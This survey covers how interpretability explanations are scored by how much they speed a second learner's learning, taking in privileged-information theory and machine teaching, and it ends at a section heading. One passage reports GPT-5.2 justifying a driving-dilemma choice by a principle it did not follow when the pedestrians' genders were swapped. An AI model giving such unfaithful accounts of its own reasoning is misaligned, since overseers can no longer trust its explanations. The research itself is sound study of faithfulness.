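# Measuring interpretability by how much faster a second learner learns

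## Scoring an explanation by what a student learns from it

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Some explanations, called attributions, score each part of an input, such as each word of a review, by its importance to the output. Others describe the model's reasoning in sentences, or show the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. The field has no agreed test for telling a good explanation from a bad one. One family of methods tests an explanation by giving it to a second learner and measuring how much more accurate that learner becomes, or how many fewer examples it needs.

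The model under study is the teacher, and the second learner is the student. The student may be a neural network, a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations), a language-model agent or a person. An explanation is any information about the teacher that the student gets beyond the inputs and the labels to be learned, including access to the teacher's internals. The student's learning curve plots its accuracy on new cases against the number of examples it has studied. A helpful explanation raises this curve, but it is harder to tell whether a higher curve means that anyone has understood the teacher.

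### From looking at examples to predicting the model

For years researchers mostly judged explanations by eye. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal examples as evidence. One in five ran a test with users. Judging by eye is unreliable because an explanation can look plausible without describing the model accurately. The review cites a finding that saliency maps, which shade the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on, can look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no classifier. Conversely, an explanation that looks odd may accurately describe a model that learned something odd.

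The methods also disagree about which words mattered most, so they cannot all be right. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) applied seven attribution methods to sentiment analysis and compared the top 10% of words each one picked. One pair of methods shared 49% of these words, and every other pair shared 30% or less, compared with the 10% expected from random picking.

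*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people conflate when they judge explanations by inspection. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice means how closely it resembles the one a person would give. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A text generator that has learned to imitate human explanations can produce very plausible ones that are not guaranteed to be faithful.

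Scoring explanations by prediction goes back to a stricter idea, simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By that standard, a deep decision tree or a linear model with many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed two experiments, among other remedies. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to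 change for the model to give a different one.

Most later work uses "simulatability" in this looser sense, to mean how well someone who has the explanation predicts what the model will do. This is far easier to measure, but a person can predict an output without following any of the calculation behind it. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) introduced an early measure of this kind in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*. They divided the mutual information between people's labels and the model's predictions by the average response time, then compared the resulting bits per second with and without explanations.

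### Two readings of the learning gain

Those tests show a person an explanation of the very case in question. Measuring learning takes one more step, in which the student studies a set of examples and then faces new ones. Simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs on which the student's prediction matches the teacher's output. Write A₁(n) for the simulation accuracy after n examples with explanations, and A₀(n) for the accuracy after n examples without them. The learning gain, read as accuracy, is

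A₁(n) − A₀(n).

The other reading fixes the accuracy and counts examples. The sample complexity N(a) is the smallest number of examples at which the student reaches accuracy a, and the gain is the ratio

N₀(a) / N₁(a).

One experiment by Pruthi and colleagues shows both the accuracy gained and the examples saved. Their student learned to reproduce people's verdicts on film reviews, with or without the passages that those people had highlighted as reasons. After 600 reviews, it scored 75.5% without the highlights and 81.5% with them, a gain of 6 points. Without highlights, it needed 1,200 reviews to reach 81.1%, so the highlights cut the number of examples needed by about half. At 1,200 reviews, the same kind of highlights raised accuracy by only 2.9 points, so a gain in points is hard to interpret without the number of examples.

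The accuracy gain also depends on how much room the student had to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible, 1 − A₀, where A₀ is the student's starting accuracy. Going from 90% to 95% is half of the possible gain, while going from 60% to 65% is an eighth.

The two readings can also rank explanations in opposite orders if the learning curves cross, because the ranking then depends on which part of the curves is compared. An explanation whose curve lies above another's throughout ranks higher on both readings. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such crossings with representations, the transformed versions of an input that a network computes. They trained probes, scored by loss (lower is better), to recognise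 handwritten digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on a different set of images (CIFAR-10), the raw pixels, and the compressed code of an autoencoder trained on the digits themselves.

| What the student receives | Loss after 60 examples | Loss after 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer of the CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
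| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder code | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

At 60 examples the autoencoder code looks best. A researcher who needs a loss of 0.1 would do worst to choose it.

Whitney and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the label of each input is the parity of some hidden subset of its d bits (whether an odd or even number of them are on). One student receives a noisy copy of the label that is right, say, nine times in ten, so it scores 90% from the start and never improves. Another student receives the raw bits, which help little at first, but once it has seen d linearly independent examples it can solve for the subset exactly. With few examples, the noisy copy shows the larger gain, though it contains nothing about the rule.

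### A worked example

A small invented case shows how an explanation can reduce the number of examples a student needs. Each input has ten features, each on or off. The teacher answers yes when two particular features have particular settings, say feature 3 on and feature 8 off, and no otherwise. The student knows the form of the rule but not which features or settings it involves. There are 45 pairs of features and four possible settings per pair, so there are 180 candidate rules.

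How many examples will do? Learning theory has a standard bound, which Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, state in notes for a Princeton course and Wortman Vaughan (2011), in *PAC Bounds for Finite Concept Classes*, proves in a few lines. Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad candidate agrees with the teacher on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With |H| candidates in all, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This chance stays below a chosen limit δ as long as

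m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With an error ε of 0.1 and a failure chance δ of 0.05, the bound for 180 candidates is (5.19 + 3.00) / 0.1, so 82 examples suffice. If an explanation names features 3 and 8, its only effect is to cut the candidates to the four settings. The bound then becomes (1.39 + 3.00) / 0.1, so 44 examples suffice.

Both figures are guarantees for any distribution of inputs, and a student will often need far fewer examples. Suppose the ten features are independent coin flips. Every wrong candidate then disagrees with the teacher on at least a quarter of inputs, and adding up each wrong candidate's chance of fitting every example shows that 23 examples suffice without the explanation and 6 with it. That is a reduction by a factor of almost four, compared with less than two under the general bound, for the same rule and explanation. A ratio of sample complexities therefore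 depends on the data and the student as well as the explanation, and it is risky to apply it to another setting.

The calculation also assumes that the explanation is true. If it had named features 2 and 9, all four remaining candidates would have been wrong. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) develop a general theory along these lines in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*. The learner is given an explanation in advance of how a model should behave, which restricts the class of models it considers.

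### What the student learns, and when it sees the explanation

In the conjunction example, the teacher's outputs match the correct answers. Usually they differ, so the meaning of a gain depends on what the student is trained to predict. If the student predicts the teacher's outputs, it has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes too. If it predicts the true labels, a gain shows that the explanation helps with the task, but may show nothing about the teacher. If it predicts a property held in the teacher's internals, such as a word's part of speech, the student is typically a probe (a small classifier), and the gain reflects how easily the probe can read that property from the internals.

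A teacher's outputs are easy to confuse with the true labels because a good teacher is mostly right. The sentiment classifier that Pruthi and colleagues used as a teacher was correct on 93.5% of test reviews, so a student that ignored it and judged every review correctly would reach a simulation accuracy of 93.5%. That student can be distinguished from one that learned to imitate the teacher only on the reviews the teacher got wrong.

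Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about a passage. Reading the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B had written for another question on the same passage raised GPT-5-mini's exact-match accuracy at predicting Llama by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy at predicting the other models by an average of 18.2 points. So roughly three quarters of the gain had little to do with Llama in particular and probably came from help with the passage.

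Showing the student an explanation of the test case itself can give away the answer, a failure known as leakage. For example, an attribution could highlight the first word of a film review whenever the teacher's output is negative and the second word whenever it is positive. A student that sees the highlights at test time can score 100% without learning anything about film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues therefore show explanations only during training, which makes the explanations what learning theorists call privileged information. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, keep explanations at test time so that their algorithmic student sees what a participant in a user study would see. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also supplies explanations for unseen cases.

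Work on language models often has no training stage. Mayne and colleagues show a predictor model one question, the teacher's answer and the teacher's own explanation, then ask it to predict the teacher's answer to a similar question. In the comparison condition, the predictor sees the same question and answer without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer gets no credit. Across 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Because this gain comes from a single example, it can't be expressed as a number of training examples saved.

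### Four tests of understanding

Researchers disagree about how such a gain relates to faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) instead describes simulatability as a measure of usefulness. Mayne and colleagues' principle seems sound, but their measurement relies on the converse, that a helpful explanation must be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a counterexample in which an attribution highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, but learn nothing true about how the model works. If the task has two possible answers and the users can solve it themselves, they could also predict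 the model's output.

"Understanding" can be split into four things that an experiment can check. The conjunction rule shows how a student can have some of them without the others. Suppose feature 5 happens to have the same value as feature 3 in all the available data, and an explanation wrongly names features 5 and 8.

The student can predict new cases, because the rule "feature 5 on and feature 8 off" gives the teacher's answer on any input from the same source. The 44-example guarantee holds exactly as it did for the true explanation, so the learning gain can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

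The student fails when asked to name the features that cause the output, but only someone who already knows the model's rule can grade the answer. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, therefore uses language models fine-tuned to follow known decision trees over ten named fields.

An explanation can be scored by how well it helps the student predict what the teacher will do when something is changed. For example, if feature 3 is switched off while feature 5 stays on, the teacher's answer can flip when the student doesn't expect it to. The difficulty of the test depends on which changes are chosen. Mayne and colleagues use real records that differ from the original in at most two features, because artificial edits can produce medically inconsistent patients. As a result, the test can't separate features that always change together in the data. The method still catches some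 striking failures. Given a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained its choice to continue straight by a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

An explanation that helps a network learn may not help a person, because a network can use information that no human reader could take in. In the extreme case, Pruthi and colleagues point out, an explanation consisting of all the teacher's weights would give perfect simulation accuracy. They restrict explanations to forms that people can read, such as highlighted words, but a person and a network may still learn different things from the same explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that tests without people are most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure involved. Chen and colleagues use algorithmic students to choose which explanations to test on people,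 and then run the human study.

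## Theory: extra information available only during training

Pruthi and colleagues showed explanations to their student only during training. Learning theorists had already studied this arrangement, which Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called learning using privileged information. The student trains on triples (x, x*, y) instead of the usual pairs (x, y), where x is an input, y is its label, and x* is extra information about the example. It must then label new inputs from x alone.

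Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give the example of a biopsy in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. The input x is the image, y is whether the tissue is cancerous, and x* is the pathologist's written report. Reports exist for past cases, but a surgeon who needs an answer during an operation can't wait for one. In another example, the student predicts the outcome of an operation from what doctors knew beforehand, and x* is a record of the complications that followed.

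Vapnik and Izmailov call the source of x* an "Intelligent Teacher". In these examples the teacher is a doctor, and there is no model to explain. The same mathematics applies to interpretability if y is a model's output and x* is an explanation of that output.

### SVM+: replacing the slack variables

A support vector machine separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by a flat boundary w·x + b = 0, and it keeps the boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples. Often no flat boundary gets every example right. Each example i then receives a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short of the required distance. The machine solves this problem:

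minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A small ‖w‖ means a wide gap between the classes, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. An example with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side of the boundary.

With N input features and n examples, the machine has to find the N coordinates of w and n slacks. Each new example adds another slack, so there are always more unknowns than examples. If the classes are separable, there are no slacks to find. Vapnik and Izmailov guessed that this difference explains why learning is so much slower when no boundary separates the classes.

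Their method, SVM+, computes the slacks from the privileged information. In its simplest form it sets ξᵢ = w*·x*ᵢ + b* and solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + b*) and w*·x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0.

The constant γ controls how freely the slack function can vary. After training, the student discards w* and b* because it doesn't need slacks to label a new input.

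Suppose there are 10,000 biopsies and each report is summarized as five numerical ratings. An ordinary SVM estimates 10,000 separate slacks, while SVM+ computes them from a function with six parameters, one weight per rating and a constant. If the ratings show that a case was unclear, the function can give that image a large slack, and the boundary doesn't have to shift to accommodate it. But two images with the same ratings must have the same slack, so ratings unrelated to which images are hard can leave the student with a worse boundary.

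### From 1/ε² examples to 1/ε

In the conjunction example, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grew as 1/ε. One candidate rule was exactly right, so a single mistake eliminated a candidate.

If even the best available rule errs on 30% of inputs, a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule, so the student has to compare error rates. An error rate measured on n examples fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so telling a rule with 30% error from one with 30% + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

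Vapnik and Izmailov state both cases in terms of the VC dimension h, a measure of capacity equal to the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. When some rule fits all the training data, the bound on the error shrinks as h/n, up to logarithmic factors. When none does, the error can exceed the training error by order √(h/n). At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the first case needs 20 examples and the second needs 400. Vapnik and Izmailov compare 320 examples with 100,000, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.003.

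The saving is a factor of 1/ε, so it grows with the accuracy required. It is 20 at an error of 0.05 and 100 at 0.01. In the conjunction example, by contrast, naming the two features divided the general bound by the same factor at every ε.

Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate how slacks could restore the fast rate by imagining an oracle that gives the student the slack of every training example under the best rule in the class. The student looks for any rule f with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for all i. A single violation eliminates a candidate, so elimination works again even though the best rule makes mistakes. The student's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most order h/n.

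In practice, nobody can supply those slacks, so SVM+ has to learn the slack function from the same n examples. Its error bound includes the share of new cases on which the learned function would allow an error. In standard situations, that share approaches its best value only at the rate √(h*/n), where h* is the capacity of the slack functions, so the bound converges at the slow rate again. To avoid this, Vapnik and Izmailov need an x* that makes the slack function converge faster. They call it a "guess" that a good teacher can choose such an x*.

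The fall from 400 examples to 20 is therefore a best case, which requires independent examples from one source, low-capacity slack functions that closely approximate the true slacks, and fast convergence on x*. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, add that the proof covers only the families of rules that support vector machines use.

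### Similarity control and knowledge transfer

Vapnik and Izmailov describe two mechanisms by which x* can help. One is similarity control, which SVM+ uses. An ordinary support vector machine uses its training inputs only through their pairwise similarities K(xᵢ, xⱼ). SVM+ also uses the similarities K*(x*ᵢ, x*ⱼ) between the extra information for each pair of examples. If two biopsy images differ in their pixels but have nearly the same report, SVM+ treats them as about equally hard to classify.

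Knowledge transfer works by teaching the student to estimate parts of x* for itself:

1. Learn a rule that predicts y from x*.
2. Approximate this rule by a weighted sum of a few functions of x*, called frames.
3. For each frame, fit a regression that predicts its value from x.
4. Train the final classifier on the predicted values.

For biopsies, a frame might measure how strongly a report suggests that abnormal cells are spreading, and the student would learn to estimate this from the image. The hope is that each frame is easier to learn than the whole rule. If the rule in step 1 is linear, its only frame is the rule's own score. Predicting that score from x is about as hard as the original problem, so Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement.

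They tried knowledge transfer on detecting targets in aerial video. The student had 15 features from a wide-view, low-resolution camera, and x* consisted of 116 features from a narrow-view, high-resolution one. With 192 training examples, the largest number they tried, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error between a classifier that used only the wide-view features and one that had the high-resolution features at test time. The student still made twice as many errors as the classifier with the high-resolution features.

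### Generalised distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, proposed a simpler method that works with any kind of learner. They first train a model to predict y from x*; call it the privileged model. They then record its soft labels, meaning the probabilities it assigns to each class, such as 0.55 for cancer and 0.45 for no cancer. Finally, they train a student f that sees only x, by minimising

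(1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target, sᵢ is the soft label, and λ sets how much the student imitates the privileged model instead of fitting the true labels. A temperature setting controls how even the soft labels are.

To argue that this should save examples, Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare two bounds on the student's excess error. Write n for the number of examples, F for the capacity of the student's class of rules, and F* for that of the privileged model's class. A student that learns alone has a bound of order F/√n + a, where a is the error that remains because no rule in its class is exactly right. A student that imitates has a bound of order (F + F*)/n^α + a*, where a* is the privileged model's own remaining error plus the student's error in copying it. Imitation is better if F* is small, a* is below a, and α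 is above ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe α is usually above ½, because a soft label carries more information than a hard one. They do not prove it, and Provodin and colleagues consider the requirement hard to satisfy in general.

Four simulations show that how much extra information helps a student depends on the kind of information. Each student was a linear classifier with 50 input features and 200 training examples.

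| Privileged information x* | Student alone | Student after distillation | Privileged model, with x* at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact distance to the true boundary (training labels are noisy) | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Noise-free copy of the input | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| Values of the three relevant features, the same three for every example | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Values of three relevant features, a different three for each example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

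The privileged model does far better with the noise-free copy, but the student gains almost nothing because x* contains no information about the noise in the test inputs. The case in the last row matters most for interpretability. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare it to drawing a box around the relevant part of each image, and it also resembles highlighting different words in each review. The highlighted features determine the label, but the student still gains nothing because a single linear rule can't use features whose relevance changes from one example to the next. A zero learning gain can therefore come from the student's limitations even when the explanation is true.

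Provodin and colleagues repeated the first simulation with more data. The distilled student scored 95% at every size. Without distillation, the student scored 87% with 200 examples, 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. Distillation therefore let the student reach 95% with about a tenth as many examples. Provodin and colleagues take the shrinking gap in accuracy as evidence that the benefit is limited to small datasets, but the gap has to close once both students approach the same ceiling. Their stronger objection is that in practice nobody is likely to have information as good as the exact distance to the true boundary.

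Their results on more realistic data are discouraging. In several published experiments, either the student without x* caught up when trained for longer, or the benefit remained when a constant replaced x*. On four real datasets, from areas including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, current methods did no better than a model that never used x*.

Distillation can also help by supplying more labels. In one of Lopez-Paz and colleagues' tests, the student classified noisy photographs, while the privileged model was given clean versions. Distillation on the 300 labelled photographs did not help. The student improved only when the privileged model supplied soft labels for all 50,000 training photographs, and much of that improvement may come from having more labelled examples.

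### A limit on how rich the information can be

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a limit on how much extra information can help one natural method. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the rule with the fewest training errors. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) introduced a privileged version in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*. In the yes-or-no case that Sharoni and Sabato analyse, the student chooses a classifier that reads x together with a filter that reads x* and marks training examples to ignore. The student minimises the number of examples that the filter marks or the classifier gets wrong.

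Marking an example counts the same as misclassifying it, so the filter can't lower the total below the number of errors that ordinary ERM would make. Any better guarantee must come from faster convergence, which depends on the combined capacity of the classifier and filter. Let d be the VC dimension of the classifiers and d* that of the filters. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the combined capacity is d + d*. Sharoni and Sabato constructed a counterexample in which d* = d and the combined capacity reaches 3d, and they found that the original proof had quantifiers in the wrong order. Their corrected upper bound is about 13.8(d + d* + 1).

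They then compared the error guarantees with and without x*. The guarantee with x* can be better only if d* is at most about 2.25d. A very flexible filter can excuse almost any set of training examples, and the student has too little data to learn which excuses will generalize to new examples.

This limit matters if x* consists of a model's activations. A linear filter on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, so the guarantee could improve only for a student whose own class has a VC dimension above roughly 1,800. A filter on a few importance scores would fall well within the limit. But the result only compares worst-case upper bounds, so a student may still benefit beyond the limit. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that x* could, for example, make training computationally easier by identifying outliers.

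The analysis also shows that this kind of help requires training data that no single classifier fits perfectly. If some classifier fits every example, Sharoni and Sabato's condition for a better guarantee never holds. This is often the case for a student that predicts a model's outputs, because a trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same input. The labels then have no noise, and slack is needed only if the student's rules are too simple to reproduce the model. The explanation in the conjunction example still reduced the number of examples needed, but by removing candidate rules.

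### Putting a value on privileged information

The guarantees so far each apply to only one learning method. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) object that this is true of the whole field, including work by Penaloza and colleagues (2026) on distilling privileged information into language models. For a language model, x* can be text, such as a worked solution, that is available only during training.

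Bokov and colleagues distinguish between the potential and the realisation of x*. Its potential is how much a learner could gain if it kept x* at test time, and its realisation is how much of that gain remains without x*. The noise-free copy in the table above had a potential of 22 points, of which the student realised about 2.

Their measure uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a weighted mixture of rules, starting from a set of prior weights fixed before the data arrive. For a rule with training error r, compute exp(−λr), where λ is a positive constant, and average this over the prior. The average, Z, is large if rules that fit the data are common under the prior. Let Z* be the same average for rules that may also read x*. The potential is

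ΔZ = ln Z* − ln Z.

ΔZ is positive exactly when x* reduces the training error by more than it adds in complexity, and in that case the learner that keeps x* has the tighter error guarantee. A researcher can estimate ΔZ from the training data before fitting either learner. A sufficient condition for realisation is that ΔZ exceeds λD, where D is the rise in training error when the learner that used x* has to work without it. The student then has a better error guarantee than a learner that never saw x*.

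In one experiment, the student estimated a mixture of two clusters from eight points, and x* gave the cluster each point came from. Bokov and colleagues varied how much the clusters overlapped and averaged over 14 datasets at each setting. The correlation between ΔZ and the improvement on test data was 0.911. In another experiment, with 50 training points, x* indicated how reliable each label was. As the researchers added noise to x*, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy fell towards zero together.

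These experiments test potential much more than realisation. In both, the same parameters describe the learner with and without x*, so removing x* causes no extra loss. The guarantees also require a bounded loss, which the experiments did not use. A tighter guarantee does not prove that the error is lower. For large models, Z may be hard to compute.

Bokov and colleagues assume that x* is a property of the data, generated independently of the learner. This assumption could fail when x* is an explanation of a model, because someone may have tuned the explanation to speed up one particular student.

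### What counts as privileged information

These conditions for learning from fewer examples all concern capacity, fit and rates of convergence, and none requires that a person be able to read x*. In the simulations, one of the most useful kinds of extra information was each example's distance to the boundary, a single number that does not show which features produced it. Vapnik and Izmailov define the amount of knowledge a teacher can pass on as the capacity of the student's class of rules divided by the capacity of the class that works on x*.

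With SVM+, very little of a readable explanation may reach the student. Lapin and colleagues (2013), in a paper also titled *Learning Using Privileged Information*, showed that a support vector machine with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution. So a pathologist's report, however detailed, has the same effect on the final classifier as a set of weights on the training images.

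The information doesn't have to suit the task either. *Ordering as privileged information* (Vacek, 2018) studies classifiers that give each input a score and answer yes above a threshold. The privileged information is an ordering of the training examples, and the student considers only classifiers whose scores roughly follow it. Those classifiers differ mainly in where they put the threshold, so the student needs fewer examples to choose among them. Vacek's bound on the error shrinks as n^(−3/4) over part of its range, where n is the number of training examples. At an error of 0.05, that would mean about 54 examples instead of the 400 needed at a rate of n^(−1/2).

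Vacek notes that the ordering should ideally correspond to a good classifier, but that the rate of convergence does not depend on this. The rate measures how fast the student approaches the best rule it is allowed to consider. With a poor ordering, even that rule may be inaccurate, so the student can converge quickly and still classify poorly.

Accuracy can also rise when x* doesn't describe what the student is trying to predict. Sharoni and Sabato mention that x* might help identify unreliable crowdsourced labels. A student that ignores those labels could learn to recognise cancer from fewer images, even if x* contained only the annotators' names.

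## Theory: how few examples a helpful teacher needs

A teacher can help a student by choosing its training examples, as well as by attaching privileged information to examples that arrive by chance. Machine teaching is the study of how few examples the student needs when a teacher who already knows the answer chooses them. In this field, "teacher" means the person or program that picks the examples, which may be separate from the model being explained.

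A teacher who knows a rule may still need to teach it by example. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can sort rocks into types but can't transfer that ability directly to a student, and so shows the student well-chosen samples. Similarly, anyone who can run a trained network can find its answer to any input, but no one can take in millions of weights. A few well-chosen inputs, with the network's answers, may be easier to learn from.

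### Two examples instead of thousands

Suppose 1,000 points lie on a line, and a rule labels every point before a certain one "no" and the rest "yes". There are 1,000 candidate rules, one for each point that could be the first "yes". A teacher who knows the rule shows the last "no" and the first "yes". Only one rule fits both examples, so a student who fits them has learned the rule.

A student that chooses its own questions can start in the middle. If point 500 gets a yes, the first yes is at 500 or below, and otherwise it is above 500. Each label halves the candidates, so 10 labels are enough. A student that receives random points has to wait until some of them fall close to the boundary. The table assumes the boundary is well away from both ends of the line.

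| Points the student may get wrong | Random examples, for a 95% chance of success | Examples the student chooses | Examples a teacher chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 100 | about 35 | 4 | 2 |
| Fewer than 10 | about 370 | 7 | 2 |
| None | about 3,700 | 10 | 2 |

According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of examples a student needs to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε if the examples are random and as log(1/ε) if the student chooses which questions to ask. A teacher needs only two examples, however small ε is. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, explains that a student who asks questions still has to explore to find the boundary, while a teacher can guide the student there.

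Picking one rule out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so two labels supply at most two. Most of the information comes from which points the teacher chose to show.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this count into a general measure. Let C be a class of candidate rules and c the one to be taught. A teaching set for c is a set of correctly labelled examples that c fits and every other candidate in C fails to fit. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

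TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

A helpful teacher needs two examples each for the points on a line and the earlier conjunction rule, "feature 3 on and feature 8 off". For the conjunction, the teacher shows two inputs that both get a yes and differ in every feature except 3 and 8. Every other pair of features includes at least one that differs between the inputs, so no other candidate rule fits both.

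Naming the two features cut the number of examples needed from 23 to 6 when the inputs were random, but only from 2 to 1 when a teacher chose them. With a teacher, one example is enough because a single yes reveals the settings of both named features. The measured value of an explanation therefore depends on how well the student's examples were chosen.

Some simple classes of rules are very hard to teach. In one that Goldman and Kearns describe, one rule labels every input "yes", and each of the others labels all but one input "yes". With 1,000 inputs, teaching the "always yes" rule takes all 1,000 examples, the most that any class of that size can require, because each example rules out only one possible exception. A student that always guessed "yes" would make at most one mistake, whichever rule was true, so the difficulty comes from requiring the student to find the rule exactly. Explaining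 a model is difficult for the same reason, because no small set of ordinary outputs can show that the model has no exceptions.

### Codes between teacher and student

A teacher and student could make almost any class of rules look easy to teach by agreeing on a code in advance, which learning theorists call collusion. They could number the inputs and the rules, and the teacher could then show input 5 to mean rule 5, whatever the input's label. One example would always be enough, but the student would learn nothing from its label.

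Goldman and Kearns prevent it by requiring the examples to work for any student who chooses a rule that fits them. This also rules out some sensible reasoning. In the class with exceptions, a student might conclude "always yes" after one ordinary example, assuming that a helpful teacher would have shown any exception.

*Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993) sets a looser condition for teachers tailored to a particular student. The teacher's examples must be correctly labelled, and if they lead the student to the right rule, adding more correctly labelled examples must not change the student's conclusion.

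The condition rules out a code for points on a line in which showing point 700 means "the first yes is point 5" and showing point 900 means "the first yes is point 8". Both points get a yes under both rules, so a student who sees both must conclude that the first yes is 5, since point 900 is just another true example, and by the same argument that it is 8. The condition does allow the teacher and student to agree that the teacher will always show the first yes. The student then assumes the highest boundary that fits, and more true examples never change that conclusion. With this convention, the student needs one example instead of two.

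Recursive teaching extends this kind of reasoning to other classes. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that finds the rules that take the fewest examples to identify, removes them from the class, and repeats the process with the rest. A student who knows this order can assume that the teacher would have taught an easier rule with its own examples. In the class with exceptions, the first round removes every rule with an exception, because each takes only one example to identify. Only "always yes" remains, so the worst case falls from 1,000 examples to one.

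*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) works out how few examples a teacher can use under Goldman and Mathias's condition. Two rules clash if each one fits the other's teaching set, as the two coded rules did. The paper proves that a teacher satisfies the condition exactly when no two rules clash, so its method, no-clash teaching, needs the fewest examples of any method that satisfies the condition.

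It also shows how much coding between teacher and student the condition still allows. Suppose two inputs, A and B, have unrelated labels. The teacher shows A if the labels match and B if they differ. A student who sees "A: yes" concludes that B is also a yes, and one who sees "B: yes" concludes that A is a no. Another true example could only confirm the student's conclusion, so the condition allows this code. Fallat and colleagues proved that the saving holds for any number of inputs. If coin flips decide the labels of 100 inputs, 50 examples can give the student all 100 labels, although there is no pattern to learn.

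Fallat and colleagues object that the student must know the teacher's convention in advance. The teacher could just as well show B for a match and A for a difference, and the same four examples would then stand for different rules. Fallat's group proposes a stricter condition, which forbids a teaching plan if its example sets could be reassigned to the rules in another valid way. When this condition is applied to every finite part of a class, any finite class again needs as many examples as it does under recursive teaching, which is all 100 for the coin flips. But *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) still calls Goldman and Mathias's version the most commonly accepted, and that version permits the code.

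In Trimbach and Littman's *Teaching with IMPACT* (2019), examples arrive at random, and the teacher can only withhold some of them in each of several rounds. It can't invent, relabel or reorder examples, and the withheld ones still count towards the total. Each round teaches one part of a larger formula. With this help, an efficient student can learn Boolean formulas that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient student could learn from random examples alone. They point out that a teacher could supply the rounds as privileged information by marking each example with the rounds it belongs to.

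These conditions all apply to labelled examples, which are either true or false. A highlighted word is neither, so the conditions don't directly prevent a hidden channel in an explanation optimised to help a student.

### When the teacher misjudges the student

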